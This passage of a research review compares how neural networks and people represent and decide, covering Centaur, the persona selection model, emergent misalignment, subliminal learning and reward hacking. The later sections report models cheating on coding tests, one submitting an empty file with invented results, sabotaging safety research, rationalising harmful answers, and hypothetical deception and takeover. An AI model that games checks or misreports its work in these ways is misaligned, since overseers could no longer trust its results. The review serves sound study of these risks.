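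They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. The fall in playing strength supports this better than the probe results do. The probes had also been trained only on ordinary positions, so some of their drop in accuracy may come from the probes themselves, and they still detected most of the concepts at well above chance.

The concepts also became harder to read deeper in the network, with accuracy falling from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues see this as a drift towards alien representations. A simpler explanation is that the last layers have to decide on a move and no longer need a full description of the position. The board also became harder to read in the last layer of Othello-GPT.

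This doesn't show that human games caused the weakness on shuffled boards. AlphaZero also learned from games that began in the ordinary starting position, so shuffled boards would have been out-of-distribution for it too. Othello offers a closer comparison, because Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network on championship games and on random games. The championship network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game network. Experts avoid legal moves that are bad, so their games show less of what the rules allow. But the random-game network had about 180 times as many games to learn from, and a fair test would give both networks the same number.

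### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks with identical outputs but different internal organisation. Each network draws one picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program made random changes to the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

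In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the conventionally trained network, changing single weights distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Both networks produce the same original picture, pixel for pixel, so no test of that picture could distinguish them. The difference would show only in a new task, such as drawing the skull with its mouth open.

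Networks trained on the same task may have less freedom to differ when the task is harder. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict the results of actions in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope. Each network received its images through a different vision model. When the vision models were transformers, the networks' internal representations generally grew more alike during training, and the researchers could connect layers from some pairs of networks with only a limited loss in planning ability. The network that used a convolutional ResNet did not clearly converge with the others.

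## How well do language models predict what people choose?

Researchers can also train a model on sequences of human decisions and test whether it predicts the next one. In psychology experiments, people choose between gambles, sort shapes into categories or learn by trial and error which of two buttons pays better. A model that predicts their choices behaves like them, but its method could be quite different from theirs.

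### A language model trained on experiments

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what followed from each choice. They trained the model to predict only the choices in this text, keeping its original 70 billion weights fixed and adjusting only a set of added weights equal to 0.15% of that number.

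To measure the fit, the researchers averaged the negative log-likelihood over choices. An even guess between two options scores 0.69.

The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised models, which are formulas that psychologists devised for particular tasks. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
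| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with a new number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores can only be compared within a row, because some tasks have more possible answers than others. In the first row, Centaur did as well as a model that gave each choice people made a probability of 0.64. The equivalent probability is 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur's lead is modest, but it beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

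The second row uses the two-step task. In its usual version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The participant then picks an alien, who may have treasure. If an unusual flight leads to treasure, someone who plans ahead will switch ships, because the other ship goes to that planet more often. Someone who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will stay with the same ship. Centaur had trained on the spaceship version and was tested on a version with magic carpets instead of ships.

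In the third row, participants chose among three options. Psych-101 contained similar games with two options and with more than three. Giving each option equal probability would score 1.10, so the specialised model's 0.98 mainly shows that settings fitted to a two-option game transferred badly to this one.

Binz and colleagues also used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, with stories that were not in Centaur's training data. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did. But Centaur had been trained on the same task with a story about spaceships, so it may have kept better track of choices and rewards, which participants' brains also have to track. In a second test, people read simple sentences unrelated to any choice, and fine-tuning raised the correlation with brain activity by only 0.007, barely distinguishable from zero.

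Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models, with no training on the task, could write out patterns of brain activity that correlated highly with human ones. Their prompt included an example of such a pattern, so this finding shows how easily a high correlation can arise but doesn't test Centaur's own representations. They also dispute a result about response times. People take longer over choices they are unsure of, and Centaur's uncertainty predicted those times better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is calculated from the predicted choice probabilities, so any model with accurate probabilities would do well, however it produced them.

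### How much comes from a person's habits?

Centaur uses a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one. Many of the specialised models did too, but each specialised model used the same parameter values for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit such models to each person.

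In an invented example, half the participants press the left button 80% of the time, whatever they see, and the other half press it 20% of the time. The best fixed prediction for everyone is a 50% chance of pressing left, which scores 0.69. A model that infers each person's habit from their earlier choices scores 0.50. This advantage of 0.19 is larger than Centaur's average lead over the specialised models, yet the model uses no information about the task.

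Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in earlier choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when the task was removed from its input. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed.

People have habits, so a good model of behaviour should use them. Relying on habits becomes a shortcut if the model doesn't account for the task, because its predictions stay the same when a change in the task would lead people to choose differently.

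### Ordering the model to answer J

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this at Zhejiang University on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. In one, participants learned which trees grow well in which garden. The others were a judgement based on several cues, a game with many slot machines whose payoffs were related, and a reinforcement learning task with several goals. Liu and Ding changed Centaur's input in three ways:

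- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what participants saw and did.
- They removed everything except the choices themselves.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J at the marker that precedes each choice, whatever the rest of the text said.

Both without instructions and with the misleading instruction, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two. When given only the choices, it beat the specialised models on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

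The test with the letter J is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict participants, and the record showed participants who did not always press J. After several such choices, a good predictor should infer that this person isn't following the instruction. Someone told to press J would do so, but a person asked to guess someone else's next choice might well ignore the instruction. A fairer test would let Centaur make every choice itself. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* does report in its summary that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions.

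Centaur did best on every task when its input was intact, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, notes that four tasks are too few to refute the whole approach, but thinks the burden of proof has shifted to its supporters. The article says that Centaur still chose the correct answers when given the instruction "Please choose option A", but Liu and Ding measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices people had made, whether or not those were correct.

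A broader test supports Centaur's defenders. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. Across 27 experiments, they kept the participant's choices and the layout of the text, but replaced what the participant had seen and the results of each choice with generic wording. By their measure, this removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned, and the models did worse than chance.

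The models had not trained on such wording, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar text, since a model can score worse than chance only by assigning high probability to wrong answers. Still, a model that used only earlier choices should have been largely unaffected. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of trials in two experiments. This made a difference only where earlier responses determined what came next, not where the trials were independent, so the models were sensitive to how the task was built.

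These findings are compatible with Xie and Zhu's. Centaur can beat a specialised model on some tasks using only earlier choices, even if it normally uses other information as well.

### Predicting a choice and making one

In most of these tests, a model predicts one choice and then receives the person's actual choice before predicting the next. As with the cloned drivers, this can hide failures that appear once the model's inputs depend on its own earlier choices.

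Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one button pays more often for the first 50 rounds and the other does after that. A participant might press the first button 53 times, notice the change, and press the second for the remaining 47 rounds. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but if it is used to generate choices from its own previous ones, it never switches buttons.

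When Centaur played this game by itself, it adapted to the change less clearly than Llama did, and in some runs it never adapted, although it had been better at predicting the choices. This test compared the models with a standard learning formula rather than with people, but two others used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but did not show this effect when it played by itself. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, participants had to work out a rule that changed without warning. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones considerably more often than people do.

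Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself, and reported more favourable results. In the horizon task it earned about as many points as people, averaging 54.1 to their 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. In the two-step task it planned ahead in some runs and repeated previously rewarded choices in others, much as different people do. Both results may hold, because the two groups measured different features of the horizon task, and a model can match people's total score while following a different pattern of choices.

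### Assistants fit people less well than base models

Centaur was trained to predict people, whereas the models behind chatbots are post-trained for other purposes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger collection, Psych-201, to study the effect of this post-training. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants, about three and a half times as many people as Psych-101, and includes more studies of children and of different cultures. In one experiment, participants decide whether "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words.

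The researchers tested models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, on participants held back from the collection. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version. They expressed the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary.

| Change to the base model | Average loss of fit (*d*) |
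|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | 0.11 |
| Training to reason | 0.14 |
| Training to process images | 0.07 |

These effects are small. If the scores followed bell curves, a random score from the base model would beat a random score from the other model 53% of the time for a *d* of 0.11 and 54% for a *d* of 0.14, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The values are low partly because some responses are much harder to predict than others, which makes the scores vary widely. Centaur's improvement over Llama on Psych-101 had a *d* of 0.20.

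One possible explanation is that post-training makes models more certain of their answers, while people vary. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 scores 0.61. A model that gives A a probability of 0.95 has the same top answer but scores 0.93, which is worse. Both models would correctly predict 70% of the choices, so extra certainty alone would not lower accuracy. In the experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models were also less accurate, so their top answers had moved away from people's. Greater certainty may still account for part of their worse scores.

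Base models predicted people's choices better with each generation, whereas the fit to reading times worsened as models grew. But the gap between base and post-trained models has widened. For models trained to follow instructions, the gap (*d*) was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If the persona selection model is right, a related reason may be that post-training favours a single character, the assistant, over the many kinds of people in the pretraining text.

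Describing the participant to the model made almost no difference to its predictions, with effects ranging from a *d* of −0.02 to 0.02. The description was an interview placed before each transcript, with details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire answers. It did not help even in studies of development, where age is known to matter. It may have added little because the transcript already included the participant's earlier responses. Such descriptions can still make a model's answers look more like those of a whole population, but that is a different test from predicting what one person will choose.

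### When post-training helps

Post-training often reduces the fit between a model's predictions and people's choices, but not always. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base model's probabilities correlated more closely with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons.

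The result reversed in games that people played only once, where the post-trained models predicted choices better about four times as often as the base models did. They also predicted better about twice as often on choices between lotteries, and did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues think post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do. Theories of rational play describe people fairly well in a single simple game, but over many rounds people retaliate, return favours and respond to an opponent's record, and the base models predicted this behaviour better.

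The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training lowered the fit in every domain. The measures may explain part of the difference, because a correlation does not penalise overconfidence. Suppose 70%, 50% and 30% of people choose the first option in three problems, and a model gives that option probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. The model's probabilities correlate perfectly with the proportions of people, but the negative log-likelihood is much worse than if the model had given those proportions.

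Further training aimed at human behaviour can also improve the fit. Centaur predicted people better than its base model did on Psych-201 tasks absent from its training data (average *d* = 0.28, standard error = 0.10). This improvement is difficult to explain if Centaur only memorised patterns specific to its training experiments.

Smaller models transfer less well. Oh and Gobet tested their fourteen models on 18 Psych-201 experiments that were new to the models. Only three did better than a base model with 14 billion weights that had never been trained on the experiments, though all fourteen had beaten it on familiar experiments.

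### From prediction to explanation

As in the odd-one-out task, disagreement between people limits how well any model can predict them, and the best achievable score is called the noise ceiling. On familiar experiments, Oh and Gobet's models all scored so similarly that they may be close to this ceiling. With enough adjustable weights in fine-tuning, a model with 0.6 billion weights matched their copy of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger. Many kinds of system could therefore get a good score on these experiments.

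Da Pelo and colleagues make a similar point with the two-step task. They gave five general-purpose language models information about the task's current rewards but did not train them on human choices. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur, though the comparison is only rough because the researchers estimated the five models' probabilities from repeated answers. Without the reward information, two of the models scored 0.67 and 0.69, close to the score for an even guess. Evidently, a model can predict people's choices in this task fairly well if it is given information about the rewards.

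Centaur also lacks some human limits. People can hold only about three or four items in working memory, whereas Centaur has access to the whole session. O'Grady (2025), in *Science*, reports critics' findings that it recalls more digits than people do and responds faster than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. The same training method could fit data from any source, including sources that don't think.

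Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a theory of cognition and give an example of how it could help. Participants had to choose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This explanation described the choices better than three existing theories did, but not as well as Centaur did.

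The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well but the new rule did not. In these cases, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. A formula that weighs the number of positive ratings together with the experts' reliability, instead of using reliability only to break ties, fitted about as well as Centaur. Centaur's accuracy showed that the remaining choices were predictable, and the formula is a possible explanation for them.

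Accurate prediction of human choices is good evidence of human-like behaviour, and Centaur's results on new tasks are some evidence of human-like generalisation. But accurate prediction is weak evidence of human-like processing, because habits, knowledge of the rewards and a human strategy can all lead to similar predictions. To separate these explanations, researchers could change what they think drives a choice, such as an expert's reliability, and check whether people and the model respond alike. They would still have to intervene on the model's internal activity, as others have done for addition, to find out whether it weighs the ratings as people do.

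## Does a model stay human-like when training goes beyond imitation?

Centaur learned only from choices that people had made. The assistants most people use have also had training that rewards answers nobody demonstrated, and on Psych-201 such post-training made models slightly worse at predicting people's behavior. How far post-training moves a model from human behavior depends partly on how it changes the base model's ability to write as many different people.

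### One character out of many

Marks and colleagues address this question with the persona selection model, which Anthropic published in February 2026. In their account, pretraining teaches a language model to produce text as many personas, or characters with their own traits and manner, including real people, fictional characters and machines in stories. Post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant.

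Some behaviour is hard to explain unless the model is drawing on characters from its training text. While running a small vending business, Claude told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers started Claude's reasoning with a half-sentence about hiding its secret goal, and Claude completed it with "making paperclips". No plausible training would reward that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Other examples are weaker evidence. Claude writes "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, but nearly every text on the subject uses that phrase, so a model could copy it without representing any character.

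The account also predicts how a model will generalise. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt, even in ways the example doesn't show.

### Insecure code and old bird names

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code and not tell the user it was insecure. The models then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked unrelated questions. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen model. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the conversations presented the insecure code as educational.

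The user's request matters because it changes how strongly insecure code suggests malice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer slips a security hole into half of their programs, and a well-meaning one into 1%. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the first raises the probability to 34% and the second to 96%. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the odds don't change.

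Anthropic found the same pattern with cheating. When researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, it also began to sabotage safety research, unless the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating.

In another experiment, in late 2025, researchers trained models to use outdated names for birds. When asked about the United States, the models sometimes answered that it had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. The training examples were about birds, but a person who used those names would probably have lived in the nineteenth century.

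Training a model on statements about a character can work as well as training it on examples of the character's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they later prompted the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German, though they had given it no examples of this.

These results don't resemble how a person learns. A programmer who picks up unsafe habits from a bad textbook does not start wishing people harm. The models generalised more like someone who reads the code and infers what kind of person wrote it. Even that inference is questionable, since carelessness explains insecure code at least as well as malice does.

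The spread of a trait follows a fairly regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe answers on one topic, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as do-it-yourself. If *p*<sub>in</sub> is the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic and *p*<sub>out</sub> the rate on another topic, then approximately

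Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>out</sub>) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>in</sub>),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. For each pair of topics, models of different sizes and families fell near the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned on the training topic.

The slope β did depend on which layers could learn. For medicine and do-it-yourself, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If α were −0.5 in both cases, a value invented for illustration, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 90% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself answers 62% of the time with the steeper slope and 49% with the shallower one. Perhaps the last layers can learn a way of answering medical questions without much change to a shared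 representation of the character. Flattery, however, spread almost completely to new topics whichever layers the researchers trained.

### Traces of the character inside the network

If post-training selects a character that already exists, the base model should already contain the representations behind it. Several findings fit this prediction. For example, researchers found an unusually active feature in versions of GPT-4o that had become hostile after narrow fine-tuning. The same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the model more hostile, and suppressing it made the model less hostile.

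Other researchers found a direction of internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Base models have the same direction, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining, and that adding them to a fully post-trained model's activity still produces the traits. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), simple classifiers read emotion from base models as accurately as from their post-trained versions.

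Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be one-sided, because representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would find more of them. Post-training adds some features, often related to refusing requests or to questions about the model's own emotions. In one study these made up less than 1% of the total, but a count of features doesn't show how much they affect behaviour.

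### How much of the system is the character?

The persona selection model would be complete if fully understanding the Assistant were enough to predict what the system does. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it is complete, and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system, with no aims of its own. At the other, it is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

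An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses which character speaks. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, for that subject only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system would deceive its users even though none of its characters lied, and studying the characters would not reveal the deception.

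One experiment counts against the view that a post-trained model still only predicts text. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless dice problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences evidently affected what the model wrote as the user. That could mean the network has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits carry over into whatever the network writes.

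Errors are harder to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 once confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then told the user this was incorrect, and then changed its answer again. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to an author who lacks the skill to write a character well. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because almost any result fits if human-like behaviour comes from the character and strange behaviour comes from the author's limits.

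### A love of owls in a list of numbers

Models sometimes generalise in ways that have no obvious human counterpart. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the remaining numbers. The second copy also came to prefer owls.

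The effect was weak or absent when the teacher and student had different starting weights. A toy network shows a possible reason. Suppose a single adjustable weight *h* controls two outputs: 2*h* sets how often the network writes the number 7, and 3*h* sets how much it favours owls. Teacher and student both start with *h* = 1. Training the teacher to favour owls more raises its *h* to 1.5, so its output for the number 7 rises from 2 to 3. A student trained to match this output must also raise *h* to 1.5, so its owl output rises from 3 to 4.5. A student with different random starting weights might instead have an owl output of −3*h*. That student could match the teacher's number output perfectly and end up favouring owls less.

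Blank and colleagues found something similar in real models. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher's activity while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

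Shared starting weights help but aren't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students with 160 million weights each and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had learned from a neutral model's numbers.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability, among those students |
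|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In a second family of models, sharing training text increased transfer slightly more than sharing starting weights did. In both families, transfer was by far the strongest between copies of the same model.

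Part of the signal in number strings may concern characters, which would make the strings weaker evidence against the persona selection model. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, placed number strings after a description of an assistant that loves owls or one that loves trains, and measured which description led a base model to give the numbers a higher probability. With 30 strings at a time, the base model ranked an owl-lover's numbers above a train-lover's 96% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The post-trained model that had written the numbers reached only 61% when asked directly.

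So the base model already linked certain numbers to certain characters, as the persona selection model would predict. But Amram's students hardly ever named owls as their favourite animal, so a signal that a base model can detect need not pass to a student. A human reader would not link these numbers to characters, so a model can organise its behaviour around human characters and still connect them to things that mean nothing to people.

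### Rewarding whatever scores well

A model that only imitated programmers would cheat on tests about as often as they do. Reinforcement learning reinforces any behaviour that scores well, even if people rarely do it.

In a simplified version, a model attempts many coding tasks and then trains on its successful attempts. At first it cheats in 1% of attempts. Cheating always passes the tests, while honest work passes 20% of the time. Each round of training therefore multiplies the odds of cheating by five, and the share of attempts that involve cheating rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and, after four rounds, 86%. If honest work passed 95% of the time, four rounds would raise that share only to 1.2%. Cheating should therefore spread most on tasks that are hard to do honestly.

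Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass them only by cheating. Its rate of cheating on these tasks rose from 3% before the training to 38% after it.

Models can cheat even when an honest solution is available. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples in post-training, cheated in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. After reading the checking program, which never opened the classifier's file, it submitted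 an empty file with invented results. The two models differ in their whole post-training, so the gap can't be attributed to reward alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat in any run. Simple changes to the test environment removed about 88% of the cheating across models.

People also cheat to pass tests, but R1-Zero departed from human behavior in a more unusual way. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the model mixed languages within a single piece of reasoning. Its reward depended on the final answer and the format, so nothing kept the reasoning in one language. When DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, the reasoning became easier to read but performance fell slightly. This suggests that training a model to reason readably can lower its scores. It doesn't show that mixing languages improved the reasoning, because adding any goal can reduce performance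 on the original one.

### Does the character survive?

Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect a model to stay human-like. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in which a knowledgeable, helpful person could plausibly have given the desired answers. It is easier to fit such data by adapting an existing character than by building a new source of behaviour from nothing. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that the Assistant's character became a worse guide to behaviour. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight recent coding models on twenty tasks, concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. That is encouraging, though developers could also achieve it by closing loopholes in the training tasks.

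A model may also become less human-like when training goes beyond imitation. Programs like AlphaZero learned to pursue victory from reward alone, with no human character to draw on. Marks and colleagues accept that much longer post-training would give language models more chance to develop aims outside any persona, especially on tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

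Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a trained character survives reinforcement learning, and found that part of it did. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained some models to follow a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. These models still learned to cheat on coding tasks, but on text tasks unlike the coding ones, they cheated less than the original model did after the same reinforcement learning.

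In a second experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests in disguise. Halfway through, models with the trained character gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests and the original model to 82%, but by the end the rates were about equal. A character without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so that rule did not cause the delay. The character mainly affected how the models justified harmful answers. When models with the trained character gave a harmful answer, their reasoning argued that the rules did not apply 92% of the time, compared with 34% for the original model. People who break their own rules often argue the same way, so the models' excuses were still recognisably human even after the character had stopped restraining their behaviour.

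Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training from human feedback, was much more pessimistic in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. Christiano sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, but adds that no quantitative model supports a particular figure.

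The measured cases support the first part of this warning better than they support its forecast. Training with reward can clearly lead a model to game its tests, but frequent cheating doesn't establish that the model has a general goal of scoring highly. The cheating could come from habits tied to coding tasks, from a dishonest character, or from a goal that the character conceals.

These explanations call for different remedies. If learning to cheat leads to other bad behaviour because cheating suggests a bad character, explicitly asking the model to cheat during training should limit the damage, as it did for Claude. If the system pursues scores for their own sake, changing what cheating implies about the Assistant would not remove that aim. Good behaviour in conversation doesn't show which explanation is right, because such a system could play an honest assistant, as an actress can play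 a drunk without being drunk.

A more direct test would be to take a model that learned to cheat during long reinforcement learning and shift its internal activity towards honest characters, as researchers did with the hostile versions of GPT-4o. If the cheating stops, even on unfamiliar tasks, the character was probably causing it. If the model becomes more polite and apologetic but keeps rigging the tests, something else is causing the cheating.
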